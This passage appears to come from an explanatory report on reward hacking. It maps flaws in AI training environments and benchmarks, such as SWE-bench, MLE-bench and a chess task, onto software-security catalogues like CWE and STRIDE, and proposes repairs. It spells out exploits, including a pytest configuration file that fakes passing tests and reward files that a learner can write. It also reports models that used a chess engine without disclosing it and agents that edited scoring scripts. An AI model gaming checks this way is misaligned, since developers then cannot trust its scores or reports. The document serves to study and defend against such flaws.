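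The match is looser for answers shipped with the test. MITRE's *CWE-552* covers products that let unauthorised parties reach files they shouldn't, which describes an answer file left in the workspace. One of its variants, CWE-527, covers exposed version-control repositories, but it doesn't quite fit the commit-history leaks in coding tasks. The model is supposed to have the repository in those tasks, just without the commits made after the starting point.

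MLE-bench shows another gap. It kept the test answers in a protected folder, but it had created them by splitting public competition data with a fixed random seed. Anyone with the public data and the splitting script could repeat the split and recover the answers without any protected file being exposed, and the team did so for 74 of 75 competitions. The closest CWE entry is the use of insufficiently random values (CWE-330), which appears as a class in MITRE's *Weaknesses Introduced During Design*, far from the entries on file permissions.

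Weak string matching has a similar problem. CWE-187 covers comparisons that look at only part of a value, such as a password check that stops after the first few characters. WebArena's check also ignores part of the input, but it accepts a wrong answer to a question, while CWE covers comparisons that affect security. The pillar above CWE-187, CWE-697 (Incorrect Comparison), covers any bad match and is too general to suggest a repair.

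CWE has several candidates for untrusted output, but none fits exactly. MITRE's definition of *CWE-345*, accepting invalid data without sufficient checks on its origin or authenticity, fairly describes FrontierSWE's reward file. However, MITRE discourages using CWE-345 as a label because more specific entries sit below it, and describes it in a maintenance note as "more like a category". FrontierSWE could go under at least two of those specific entries, the missing integrity check (CWE-353) or the use of a less trusted source (CWE-348). CWE-501, Trust Boundary Violation, covers only the mixing of trusted and untrusted data in one structure. CWE-1426 covers unvalidated output from generative AI, but MITRE defines it by whether the output meets the "intended security, content, or privacy policy". It doesn't fit a reward file that contains a 1, because the problem is who wrote the file rather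 than its content.

Evaluation logic gaps barely fit at all. CWE-755 covers MLE-bench's swallowed errors, but the same BenchJack class also includes these cases:

- Terminal-Bench counted a run with no test results as a pass.
- FieldWorkArena checked that the last message came from the assistant and ignored its content.
- OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computing tasks, includes some tasks that cannot be done. It gave full marks on those to any model whose last action was to declare failure, so a model that gave up without trying passed 30 tasks.

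These mistakes have little in common except that they all occur in the scoring code. In CWE's terms, this class is a grouping, like "7PK - Environment".

Classes of flaws that concern who can read, write or run something generally have good matches in CWE. The matches get worse the more a class concerns whether an answer is right.

### The SWE-bench flaw

SWE-bench gives a model a bug report from a real software project and asks for a patch, a set of changes to the project's files. To score the patch, the verifier applies it to a copy of the project in a container, then restores the files that the official test changes touch, in case the patch altered them. It runs the tests in the same container and saves a log of the results. A separate program then reads the log and checks which of the required tests passed.

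The restoring step covers only the files on a list, which doesn't include new files the patch creates. Pytest, the tool that runs the tests for many of these projects, automatically loads a certain configuration file if it finds one in the project. Developers use that file for legitimate reasons, such as changing how tests report their results, but a patch can add one that makes every test report success. The restoring step leaves the file in place, pytest loads it, and the counting program accepts the passes in the log even though the bug remains.

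Wang and colleagues needed nine lines for such a file, and the same file worked on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had screened for quality. This shows what the verifier would accept, but they do not show that leading models use the exploit in ordinary runs or estimate how often anybody has cheated this way. They also concede that models might find some of their exploits hard to construct.

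The paper classifies the flaw in three ways. The summary table of the ten benchmarks lists it as untrusted output, because the verifier accepts test results that the patch could influence. The appendix of examples for each class uses it to illustrate isolation failure, because the patch and the tests share a container. The detailed description of the exploit lists both untrusted output and evaluation logic gaps, partly because the scoring program had other faults, such as automatically passing any task with an empty list of required tests. All three classifications are defensible, and they differ for the same reason that Bishop and Bailey's analysts could disagree about the link attack.

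The other benchmarks have the same problem. The classes in the summary table match the main classes in the detailed descriptions for only three of the ten. Often the detailed description adds supporting flaws, but sometimes the lists diverge. For WebArena, the table lists shipped answers and weak string matching, while the description lists shipped answers, isolation failure and untrusted output.

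These choices change the totals. In the summary table, isolation failure and untrusted output are each a main flaw in four benchmarks. If SWE-bench Verified were counted under isolation failure, as it is in the appendix, isolation failure would have five and untrusted output three. The team's conclusion that these are the two most prominent classes would still hold, but a developer using the counts to decide which to tackle first would choose isolation failure instead of finding a tie.

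### What levels, parent links and chains would settle

*Levels* would give both labellers a more specific entry to choose. "Isolation failure" covers any sharing between model and verifier. In SWE-bench, the verifier restores only part of the workspace that the model has changed, then runs its tests there. If a base-level entry described that mistake, CWE's rule of choosing the most specific entry for the root cause would lead both labellers to it. People could still argue about where the entry belongs in the hierarchy, but only once, rather than for each benchmark.

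Parent links would settle that argument in many cases, because a parent has to be a more general version of the same mistake. Scoring in a modified workspace is a kind of isolation failure, so it belongs under that entry. It makes the output untrustworthy, but it is not a kind of trust in untrusted output.

Wang and colleagues already describe one such link in prose, when they define untrusted output as a generalisation of code execution, extended from code to any signal the model can influence. In a flat list, that relationship doesn't affect the counts. With a parent link, AgentBench's code-execution flaw would count under both code execution and untrusted output. CWE-653 and CWE-345 are also related, since both sit directly under the pillar Protection Mechanism Failure (CWE-693). If one labeller chose CWE-653 and another chose CWE-345, they would still agree at the top level.

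*Chains* would record the order of events. GCVE's copy of CWE-653 lists it only as a *primary* weakness, one that exists independently of others. MITRE lists CWE-345 as either primary or *resultant*, meaning that another weakness typically causes it. In SWE-bench, the shared workspace comes first. It lets pytest load a file that the model wrote, the file falsifies the log, and the counting program accepts the log.

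The loading step resembles MITRE's *CWE-829*, which covers products that include executable functionality from outside the intended control sphere. MITRE's example is a login page that loads a weather widget from another website, which makes the page only as secure as that website. The comparison is imperfect because a website's owner can remove the widget, but a coding benchmark has to run the code the model submits.

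A real vulnerability in the code editor Eclipse Theia follows a similar pattern. When a user opened a malicious project, files in it replaced the instructions of the editor's AI assistant. Its GCVE record has two labels, CWE-829 for loading the files and CWE-1427 for the effect on the model's prompt. The labels identify both steps but not their order, which a chain would include.

The order matters for repair. Someone who took the loading of the file to be the root cause would ban that kind of configuration file from patches. That repair is weak, because after Wang and colleagues did this and more, a new exploit that hid its code in an ordinary part of the project still passed 400 of the 500 tasks. MITRE warns in its entry that lists of forbidden inputs in general are likely to miss something. The repair has to address the shared workspace by separating the submitted code from whatever records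 the results. A second container is not enough, because the tests must load the submitted code to test it.

Even with chains, people could disagree about the root cause. Someone could argue that it is the unchecked log, since the counting program received no independent evidence that any test ran. A catalogue would need a rule for such cases, for example that the root cause is the earliest mistake whose repair stops every known exploit.

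### A sample entry

The following entry is an illustration. The identifiers are invented and no such catalogue exists.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | ENV-12 |
| Name | Scoring in a Workspace the Learner Has Modified |
| Level | Base |
| Parent | ENV-1, Isolation Failure Between Learner and Verifier (class). Nearest CWE entry: CWE-653. |
| Can lead to | ENV-7, Acceptance of Results the Learner Could Have Written. Nearest CWE entry: CWE-345. |
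| Description | The verifier runs tests or scoring programs in a workspace that the learner could change, and restores only part of it first. Files that the learner added or altered can then affect how the tests run or what they report. |
| Does not cover | Reference answers that the learner can read. Verifiers that run the learner's answer as code. Tests that are sound but too few. |
| How it is introduced | *Design:* the developer scores in the learner's container because the project's software is already installed there. *Implementation:* the restoring step uses a list of known test files and misses files that the learner created. |
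| Consequence | False acceptance, often on every task that shares the verifier. In training, the learner can earn reward for changing how the tests report results. |
| Detection | List every file and program that affects the score, and ask who could have written each one. Submit an attempt that leaves the task undone and changes only the test settings. Any reward confirms the flaw. |
| Repair | Score in a fresh container, and copy in only the files that the task asks the learner to change. Run the submitted code where it cannot write the results. Treat missing results as a failure. Blocking particular file names is not enough. |
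| Observed cases | SWE-bench Verified (500 of 500 tasks), SWE-bench Pro (Python and Go projects), SkillsBench (79 of 88 tasks). Researchers built the exploits in all three. |

The "Does not cover" field gives the boundaries that Nong and colleagues had to write for themselves when they checked CWE labels. It is most useful for telling neighbouring entries apart. Without it, someone who found a copy of the answers in a modified workspace might choose ENV-12 because the problem appeared in the workspace.

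"Observed cases" should say who found the exploit. CWE entries cite CVE records, which show that a weakness has occurred in real products, but they don't need to note whether the attacker was a researcher or a criminal. For an environment, it matters whether an auditor or a model in training found the exploit, because a model in training has already received reward for it. Datasets of hackable tasks, such as Terminal Wrench, could supply more cases.

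SWE-bench Pro shows why base is a sensible level for this entry. In its Python projects, the exploit added a configuration file, and in its Go projects it added a small package. Both replaced the program that interpreted the test results. The two exploits share no code, but the flaw and the repair are the same, so one entry is enough. Variants for each language might help a reviewer know which files to look for, but they would be worth writing only for tools that many environments use.

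The exploit in the benchmark's JavaScript projects belongs under a different entry, ENV-7, because nothing in the workspace had to change. The submitted code only had to print results in the expected format, and the verifier accepted them.

### What a hierarchy adds and what it costs

The flat list meets its makers' needs. It is short enough to fit in the auditing model's instructions, and Wang and colleagues turned it into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions that a person can work through before releasing a benchmark. A four-level tree with hundreds of entries would be worse for both purposes.

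But the checklist already departs from the list. It has seven headings instead of eight, and its six questions on isolation cover three classes: isolation failure, shipped answers and untrusted output. Combining them makes sense because a developer who scores outside the model's container and keeps the answers out of it deals with much of all three. The best grouping for repair therefore differs from the grouping by cause. CWE handles this with its views, but a flat list has to use one arrangement or, as here, two that don't match.

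The larger gain is that the labels are more specific. A developer who reads "isolation failure" learns to separate the model from the verifier, but that could mean a dozen things. With ENV-12, he knows to check the restoring step and the files it misses. A hierarchy also has room for flaws that the eight classes don't anticipate, since a new base entry can go under an existing class without changing the rest. In a flat list, the flaw must either be forced into an existing class or be given a ninth, which makes old and new counts no longer comparable.

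CWE's records show how much upkeep such a hierarchy needs over time. GCVE's record of CWE-653 lists 19 rounds of changes between 2008 and the end of 2025, eight of which altered its links to other entries, and two changes of name. A note from June 2023 still allows the entry as a label because it is at base level, but the entry is listed as a class, and its last recorded change of type came in February 2024. It looks as though somebody moved the entry up a level and nobody updated the note. CWE-345, which dates from 2006, still had a note from MITRE at the end of 2025 that the different ways of failing to check an origin should become separate entries.

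Errors like these are small but hard to notice. If an entry sits under the wrong parent, every count for that parent is wrong, even though no individual label looks mistaken. MITRE has long had government funding and a full-time team for this work. A catalogue of environment flaws would start with neither, and it would cover verifiers that change faster than most software.

These drawbacks favour a small two-level hierarchy, with a handful of classes and perhaps a few dozen base entries beneath them. To reduce maintenance, the catalogue could refer to CWE where it already has a good entry, as it does for isolation failure, code execution, judge injection and excessive permissions, and add only details specific to environments, such as which files in a workspace a verifier tends to load. BenchJack's findings also suggest limiting the number of entries. Most of the 219 flaws affected either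 a single task or a whole benchmark, and a mistake in one task's tests rarely needs its own entry unless it recurs elsewhere.

Most of the writing would go into the classes that have only weak matches in CWE. The evaluation logic gaps class, for example, contains at least four unrelated mistakes, and CWE has a close model for only one of them.

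## Which environment flaws have no counterpart in software security?

The BenchJack classes that fit CWE worst concern whether an answer is correct, which security catalogues seldom cover. BenchJack also looks only for ways to score too high. Four kinds of environment flaw fall largely outside the security catalogues: verifiers that reject correct work, instructions with several reasonable interpretations, rewards that track only part of the goal, and tasks where the unintended route to reward is arguably legitimate.

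### Security policy and designer's intent

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which bind the organisations that issue CVE records, define a vulnerability partly as conditions that allow the violation of an "explicit or implicit security policy". The policy can therefore be unwritten. The owner of the inventory website may never have written down that users may see only their own items, but he could state that rule in one sentence, and it would cover every possible search. Under the same rules, issuers should normally agree when a supplier decides that its product has a vulnerability.

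Security also has disputes about definitions, but its core cases are clear. An early terminology page from the CVE Program states that no definition of "vulnerability" satisfies the whole community. It distinguishes the core cases, "universal" flaws that directly allow a compromise, from "contingent" flaws that violate only some security policies.

A task designer's intent is harder to determine. Suppose a learner has to simplify 16/64 and crosses out the two sixes, which happens to give the right answer, 1/4. Rewarding this is correct if the designer wanted correct answers but a false acceptance if the designer wanted valid reasoning, and the designer may never have considered which. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, that defining the intended reward as a correct final answer is "already a choice".

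Formal proof doesn't remove the problem, because the proof checker Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement but not that the statement expresses what its author intended. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five proof benchmarks with 4,833 findings, including trivially true statements and others that nobody could prove.

### Verifiers that reject correct work

SWE-bench Verified, in which one small configuration file could pass all 500 tasks, also rejects some correct solutions. OpenAI built it in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems and keeping the sound ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports a second audit, which covered the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers independently reviewed each task,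 and another team checked every problem they flagged.

| Finding | Tasks | Share of the 138 audited | Share of all 500 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Narrow tests, which demand one particular implementation | 49 | 35.5% | 9.8% |
| Wide tests, which check for things the description never mentions | 26 | 18.8% | 5.2% |
| Other faults | 7 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| All tasks with a material fault | 82 | 59.4% | 16.4% |

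The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model often failed, which are more likely to have faulty tests. The 16.4% is a minimum for the whole benchmark, because nobody audited the other 362 tasks. Their tests accept at least some correct solutions but could still reject others.

One example of narrow tests comes from the code checker Pylint. According to the bug report, Pylint should read type hints, but the tests import a helper function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the report. A correct fix that uses another name fails at the import, before any test runs. An example of wide tests comes from the mathematics library SymPy, where the original developers fixed three bugs in a single change. The task describes only one of the bugs, but the tests check all three.

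### Why a false rejection harms training

Suppose the learner makes eight attempts at the Pylint task. Four fix the bug, and one of those four happens to call its function `get_annotation`. The average reward is 1/8, so in the simplest version of GRPO that attempt gets a weight of +7/8 and the other seven get −1/8 each. The update discourages the three other correct fixes as much as the four wrong ones. If no attempt guesses the name, the learner gets no signal.

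None of this is a security flaw. Under the CVE rules, a condition without a security impact should not count as a vulnerability. Examples of impact are more access for an attacker, less availability, or some other breach of policy. The nearest analogy is a login page that rejects its rightful user, which reduces availability. But that user can report the problem, and the learner usually can't. Some researchers propose letting it report an impossible task or a wrong verifier, with evidence that a separate checker can confirm. The training would also have to score how often its reports are confirmed, or it could learn to report every hard task.

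Verifiers often reject correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 answers that verifiers had rejected, 38.5% of which were correct. Most of these errors came from differences in language, formatting or notation. *TinyV* (2025), which adds a small model to recheck rejected answers, attributes such errors mainly to ordinary words in the answer or the reference.

False rejections usually do less damage than false acceptances. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on sums with decimals and planted errors in the verifier. When it rejected correct answers in a common mathematical format, the models stopped using the format and reached roughly the same final accuracy as with a perfect verifier, but later. When it rewarded wrong answers that contained a certain keyword, accuracy levelled off too low or collapsed, depending on the keyword.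 *Rate or Fate?* (2026) also found that false acceptances were often more damaging at equal overall verifier quality. However, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) cautions that its results do not show false acceptances to be inherently worse. False rejections can also lower the final score. In one study that Gupta and Joshi tabulate, a model trained with false rejections finished at 51.82, against 54.46 after the researchers repaired them.

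A catalogue that omitted false rejections would also encourage people to create them. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which language models wrote new tests to close loopholes in coding tasks. The new tests were defective 61.9% of the time and rejected the task's own reference solution. Those repairs would look like progress in a count of loopholes alone.

### Instructions with several fair readings

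In training environments, it matters whether an agent misunderstood the rules, a question security reviewers seldom have to ask about an attacker. One small experiment shows that a single phrase can make a large difference.

Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated a test by Dean Valentine in which OpenAI's Astra model plays one game of chess against a strong program. The prompt includes the phrase "being evaluated on your ability to play chess", and only a win scores. The model could reach Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any human player. It used the engine in all 20 runs, winning 19 and drawing one, and never mentioned it in its final output.

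Hoang then linked the words "your own ability" to a short file that defined them as the capacity to do a task through one's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. In five runs the model opened the file first, never used the engine, and lost every game. Hoang tried 41 shorter wordings three times each, then ran the five most promising ten more times each. With three brief definitions that mentioned reasoning, the model never used the engine. It used the engine in one run of ten when "your own reasoning" replaced "your ability", and in three of ten with a definition that mentioned only knowledge.

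Five runs are few, but luck doesn't explain the difference. If the wording had no effect, there would be a 1 in 53,130 chance that all five engine-free games fell in the reworded group. The experiment gives a much weaker estimate of how often the model would still use the engine, since a model that used it 45% of the time would produce five clean runs about once in twenty attempts. The later runs suggest a low rate for the wordings about reasoning, but they cover only one model and one game.

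The reason for the change is also unclear. Hoang concludes that the result weakens the view that the model knowingly broke a rule it had understood, since a model trained to use tools could fairly count them as part of its ability. But the full definition told the model to rely on "your own mind", which is close to a ban, so a model that had understood the point all along and exploited the loose wording would probably also have stopped. The model's silence about the engine doesn't settle the matter, since it may have been hiding the engine or may have believed there was nothing to report.

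Brendan Long objected in a comment that developers can't make a model safe to use by trying every phrasing and keeping the one that works, because they need to know in advance that the model will do what they meant. That is a fair objection to treating the episode as just a problem of wording, but it concerns the model. The environment was flawed either way, because it rewarded a win without checking who had chosen the moves.

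The clearer prompt does not fix that flaw. In the ten games with "your own reasoning" in the prompt, the model used the engine once and won once, presumably in the same game. If this were training, only that game would earn a reward, so the updates would push the model back towards using the engine despite the prompt. A developer therefore has to fix the verifier as well as the instructions.

### Rewards that follow only part of the goal

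Suppose a developer values correctness and readability equally in code, but the tests measure only correctness. The learner's code initially scores 0.80 for correctness and 0.90 for readability. After some training, it scores 0.85 and 0.20. The reward has risen by 0.05 and the value to the developer has dropped from 1.70 to 1.05, even though nobody tampered with anything and every test result is accurate.

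In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a proxy reward *unhackable* if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. They show that leaving some goals out of the reward, as the tests leave out readability, usually fails to produce such a proxy. By their standard nearly every verifier is hackable, so a catalogue that listed incomplete rewards as a flaw would have to list almost every environment.

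The CVE rules address a similar difficulty in security. Getting past an inherently imperfect detection method is normally not a vulnerability under these rules, unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. For example, a virus scanner would not be considered vulnerable for missing some new viruses, but it would be if an attacker could switch it off with a crafted file.

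An environment catalogue could adopt the same threshold. Tests that ignore readability would be documented as a known limit of the environment, while a verifier that fails to check the main purpose of the task would count as a flaw. Gupta and Joshi describe a clear example of the latter, a logic benchmark in which models are supposed to work out a general rule from examples but are graded only on the labels they predict. Models trained with this kind of reward listed labels instead of finding rules, and one model did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

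The threshold will sometimes be hard to apply before training. In one of Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the verifier accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, which could look like a sensible allowance for rounding. By about step 50, the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer. Almost all attempts then earned the reward, so the models had little to learn from and their accuracy stopped improving.

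### Unintended routes that may be legitimate

GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI's auditors had judged almost impossible. In one, which involves the web framework Django, the tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description does not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from around Django 4.1 and added it because hidden tests would probably check for it.

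For a benchmark this is contamination, which is part of the reason OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. It's harder to fault as engineering. A human developer who remembered the project's solution would use it, and users would get the feature in the form the project chose. The model did not enter any forbidden part of the system, and it wrote the code that the tests were meant to check.

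A training task produces both finished work and a changed model, and the work can be good even when the model has not learned what was intended. DeepMind (2020) used the example of a student who copies another's homework and gets the right answers without learning the material. In software security, a system's owner usually cares only about what happens to the system, so there is no second product to judge.

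Whether a way of solving a task is legitimate depends on what the developer wants the model to learn. Using a chess engine is cheating if the task is meant to test chess skill, but it is good judgement if the task asks only for the best move. The same environment code can therefore be flawed for one purpose and not for another, whereas a memory error is almost always a flaw whatever the developer intended.

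### Specification or hacking?

Some researchers conclude that "hacking" is the wrong word, because the learner is doing what training selects for by finding the behaviour that earns the most reward. They place the fault in the reward specification, since the training signal doesn't reflect the developer's dislike of some of that behaviour.

A perfect specification would have to give the right value to every situation the learner could reach, and developers don't know their own wishes in that much detail. Adding a second model to catch cheating only creates a new combined reward with its own gaps. Longer tasks and stronger models also open up more unintended routes to reward, so developers who patch them one at a time will eventually fall behind.

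This argument is strongest for the flaws described above. The developer of the chess task could have closed every hole in the workspace without deciding whether using a chess engine counted as the model's ability.

The argument that environment flaws are specification problems with no counterpart in software security is weaker for the flaws that Wang and colleagues found most often, such as isolation failures. To prevent the SWE-bench exploit, a developer needs a rule that a submission must not control its own score. That rule is short, applies to any task, and doesn't require the developer to describe a good solution. It is an ordinary security policy, and the benchmark violated it. The exploit is in a way a specification problem, since the reward did not express the rule, but the repair is to separate the code from the scoring, not to rewrite the reward.

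Nobody knows whether loopholes or false rejections are more common. Wang and colleagues looked for ways to score without doing the work, so they could not have found false rejections. OpenAI looked at tasks that a model often failed, so its method was unlikely to find loopholes. On the same benchmark, Wang and colleagues found 500 tasks open to an exploit, and OpenAI found at least 82 with faulty tests or descriptions. Fixing the exploits would not fix the faulty tests and descriptions, or vice versa.

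Gupta and Joshi identify four places where errors enter training: the reference answers, the step that extracts and compares answers, the checker itself, and any access that lets the learner alter the checker or its surroundings. Security lists cover the fourth thoroughly, but they help with the other three mainly when the checker has an ordinary software bug, like the swallowed errors in MLE-bench.

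### Partial precedents in CWE

CWE includes some flaws at the edge of security. One view collects what MITRE calls quality issues, which only indirectly make vulnerabilities easier to introduce or harder to find and fix. An example is *CWE-1068*, for a product whose implementation doesn't match its documented design. It entered CWE in 2019 from a separate draft list, the Common Quality Enumeration.

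The SymPy task, whose tests check for two more fixes than its description mentions, resembles CWE-1068. MITRE prohibits using this entry to label real vulnerabilities because it is "primarily a quality issue with no direct security implications". That makes sense for a product, where outdated documentation mainly slows down maintainers, but in an environment, a mismatch between the description and the tests directly changes the reward. An environment catalogue should therefore include this type and allow its use for labelling real flaws.

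Business logic errors are a closer precedent. These are flaws in the rules an application follows, such as the order of steps in a purchase. *Business logic vulnerability*, a page by the software security non-profit OWASP, contrasts them with the usual case of a broken or missing security control. According to MITRE's *CWE Grouping* page on the subject, people need to know the business to tell such a flaw from legitimate behaviour, and automatic tools can miss it because the code produces no clear error. Both points apply to the chess task, where the program ran perfectly and the question was what counted as playing.

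MITRE acknowledges that researchers have under-studied how to classify these flaws, and that the community disagrees about whether they are a new kind of problem. As with other groupings, labellers have to look for the underlying mistake, which for these flaws is often a missing check on access or on the order of steps. One of the more specific entries, *CWE-841*, covers products that don't make users carry out required steps in order. Its example is a file server that should require a username and then a password, but transfers files to someone who sent only the password.

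This approach works because the server's designers already had a business rule that a login needs both steps. Environment reviewers can use it once the developer has stated what he wants. If the chess task says that the model must choose its own moves, engine use breaks a written rule, and the missing check for engine use becomes an ordinary flaw that a reviewer can find and label. Each entry for an ambiguous task should therefore record which reading the developer intended. False rejections don't fit this scheme even with a written rule, because the learner has followed the rule and the verifier still withholds the reward.

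## Can threat modeling and secure code review find these flaws before training?

After a developer writes down what a task should require, someone still has to check that the environment enforces it, preferably before any model trains on it. Security teams mainly do this kind of checking through threat modeling, where they use a diagram of the system to ask what could go wrong in each part, and secure code review, where they read the code, often with automatic tools. Both methods work well for finding flaws in who can read, write or run something, but they are weaker at finding mistakes in what a verifier counts as success. The most productive audits of environments so far have also included attacks on the environments.

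### Threat modeling and STRIDE

A team starts by listing its *assets*, the things it needs to protect, such as each user's private list of items on the inventory website. It then draws a *data-flow diagram* of the people and outside systems involved, the programs, the places that store data, and the flows between them. The team marks the trust boundaries on the diagram. One lies between the user's browser and the program that builds the database search, because the text that crosses it could come from anybody. For each part of the diagram, the team asks what an attacker could do to it and decides whether to remove, reduce or accept each threat.

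STRIDE is a list of six kinds of threat to ask about. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg of Microsoft proposed it in 1999 in an internal paper, "The Threats to Our Products". The letters stand for:

- **Spoofing:** an attacker passes for someone else, for example with a stolen password.
- **Tampering:** he changes data or code, such as another user's item list.
- **Repudiation:** he does something and can later deny it, because no reliable record exists.
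- **Information disclosure:** he reads data meant for others.
- **Denial of service:** he makes the system unavailable.
- **Elevation of privilege:** he gains rights he should not have, such as an administrator's.

STRIDE sorts threats by what the attacker achieves, while CWE sorts mistakes by their cause. One mistake can therefore fall under several STRIDE categories. SQL injection, for instance, can both disclose and alter data. This overlap makes STRIDE poor for labelling flaws, but STRIDE is good for finding them because a reviewer can ask whether anyone could alter a record before knowing of any mistake that would allow it.

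### A threat model for a coding task

For example, a task might ask the learner to fix a bug in a software project. The prompt contains the bug report, and the workspace holds the project's files, which the learner can edit and run. The verifier runs hidden tests and writes the result, a 0 or a 1, to a small file that serves as the reward record. The trainer, the software that updates the model's weights, reads that file.

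The most valuable asset is the accuracy of the reward record, because the trainer has no other information about whether the attempt succeeded. The hidden tests and the project's own fix are also assets, because they become useless once the learner can read them.

The main trust boundary lies between the workspace and the verifier. The learner may control everything that crosses it, even the text that the tests print. Drawing this boundary can expose a flaw. For example, SWE-bench's verifier runs its tests inside a workspace that the learner has changed, so the boundary would have to run through the verifier.

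A threat model also covers what the attacker can see. Zhong and colleagues assume that a model in training can see the instructions and the working environment but not the verifier's code. A developer who makes the same assumption should check it, for example by looking for copies of the tests in the project's version history.

The STRIDE questions can then go to each part of the diagram. For the reward record they might be:

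| Threat | Question about the reward record | A case it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Can anything other than the verifier write a record that the trainer accepts? | FrontierSWE read the reward from a file that the model could write first. |
| Tampering | Can the learner's code change the record, or the measurements behind it? | KernelBench timed code with a clock that the code could alter. |
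| Repudiation | Can a reviewer establish later which program wrote the record, and for which attempt? | Reward jumps during training, and nobody can trace the cause. |
| Information disclosure | Can the learner read the record, or logs stored beside it? | A log of failed tests shows the expected answers. |
| Denial of service | Can the learner stop the record from appearing, and what does the trainer do then? | Terminal-Bench counted a run with no test results as a pass. |
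| Elevation of privilege | Can the learner's submission run with the verifier's rights? | AgentBench ran some answers as Python code. |

The denial-of-service question is easy to overlook because a crash looks like an accident. Suppose the learner makes eight attempts. Two succeed and six fail, and three of the failures also crash the verifier. If the trainer counts a crash as 0, the average reward is 2/8, and in the simplest version of GRPO every failure gets a weight of −0.25. If the trainer instead discards attempts that have no record, the average of the remaining five is 2/5. Ordinary failures then get a weight of −0.4 and crashes get no update, so training discourages ordinary failures but not crashes, even though crashes earn no reward.

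The record-keeping used to guard against repudiation is useful here, even though a learner doesn't deny anything. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) models the events in an evaluation that can affect the reward and checks individual runs against that model. It aims to produce reusable evidence that a run stayed within its intended limits.

STRIDE does not cover every flaw. In the sorting task with three visible tests, an environment team asking about information disclosure would find that the learner can read the tests. Hiding them would stop the learner from storing the answers, but a function that sorts only lists of up to four numbers would still pass. The Pylint task, whose tests require a function name that the bug report never mentions, involves no attack. The team would have to add its own questions, such as whether a wrong solution could pass without touching anything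 forbidden and whether a correct one could fail.

### Closing one route at a time

Threat modeling usually finds several routes to the same asset. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measured what happens when a developer blocks only some of them. Agents had to improve small machine-learning models in a workspace that also contained the scoring script, and they could cheat by changing that script or by letting the training code read the test data. One defense computed the score with a clean copy of the script kept outside the workspace. Another stopped the training code from reading the test data.

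A scripted attacker tried both routes in 120 episodes per setting for each of two language models. It succeeded every time by the other route when only one lock was in place, and never when both were. The design almost guarantees this result, since the researchers built each lock for one route, but a developer who fixes only the first flaw he sees is in the same position as one with a single lock.

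By contrast, ordinary agents, which were not told to cheat, changed the scoring script in about half of their episodes and never read the test data during training. This is thin evidence that the second lock was unnecessary, because it comes from three tasks and two small models, TinyLlama and a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen. A stronger model might well find a way to read the test data. The figure of one half also pools two agent set-ups, so one may have cheated nearly always and the other hardly ever.

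The locks on the scoring script raised the median running time by 25–31% with ordinary agents. When the agent changed nothing, both locks together added about 2%.

### What reviewers find

A threat model shows where to look, and a reviewer then has to read the code there, and can use CWE as a guide. For SQL injection, for example, the reviewer finds each place where the program builds a database command and checks where the text comes from. An environment reviewer could use the sample entry ENV-12 in the same way.

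The best controlled evidence on what such lists add comes from *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022). The researchers asked 150 people, most of them working software engineers, to review 160 lines of Java that registered users for a website and contained two planted flaws. The program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log if a database error occurred, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated hash function that attackers can break.

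| Instructions to the reviewer | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the weak method |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary review | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a checklist of 22 items | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a checklist of 7 relevant items | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The paper prints the last figure as 61%, but 28 of 41 is 68%.

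Braz and colleagues conclude that reviewers who were told to focus on security were eight times more likely to detect a vulnerability, but that figure is an odds ratio. Without the instruction, 8 of 33 reviewers found at least one flaw, and with it 84 of 117 did. The odds rose about eightfold, from 8:25 to 84:33, while the probability rose threefold, from 24% to 72%, which is still a large effect for one sentence of instructions.

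The checklists produced no significant improvement. With about 40 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit, especially for the weak method, where the best group was seven points ahead of the group without a checklist. For the password in the log, however, all three groups were at 46%.

The reviewers' explanations suggest why. Most of those who had a checklist and still missed the weak method said they lacked the knowledge, and one thought MD5 was a good choice. A reminder to check the method could not help him, because he had already checked and approved it. The two security engineers who tested the exercise found both flaws before looking at the checklist.

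Environment review should benefit from the same instruction, because an engineer who reviews a task for clarity and difficulty may never look for ways to score without doing the work unless asked. The result for checklists suggests that their entries should be specific. A reviewer who doesn't know that pytest automatically loads certain files will answer "yes" when asked whether the verifier is isolated. An entry that names the files gives him that knowledge.

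Checklists may also be more useful to people writing code. Braz and colleagues cite a study in which outside testers were 2.92 times as likely to find a new vulnerability if the developers had not followed OWASP's checklist while writing the code. Careful teams may be more likely both to use checklists and to write secure code, so the checklist may not be the cause.

How well a checklist works also depends on the complexity of the code. The Swiss research magazine Horizons describes an experiment by Wurzel Gonçalves in which 70 people reviewed simple and complex code. A step-by-step checklist that told them what to check, where and when helped inexperienced reviewers find more errors in simple code. It did not make reviewers more efficient on complex code, where a plain checklist that let them choose their own approach worked better. Verifiers also range in complexity, from a few lines that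 compare two answers to programs that build and test whole projects.

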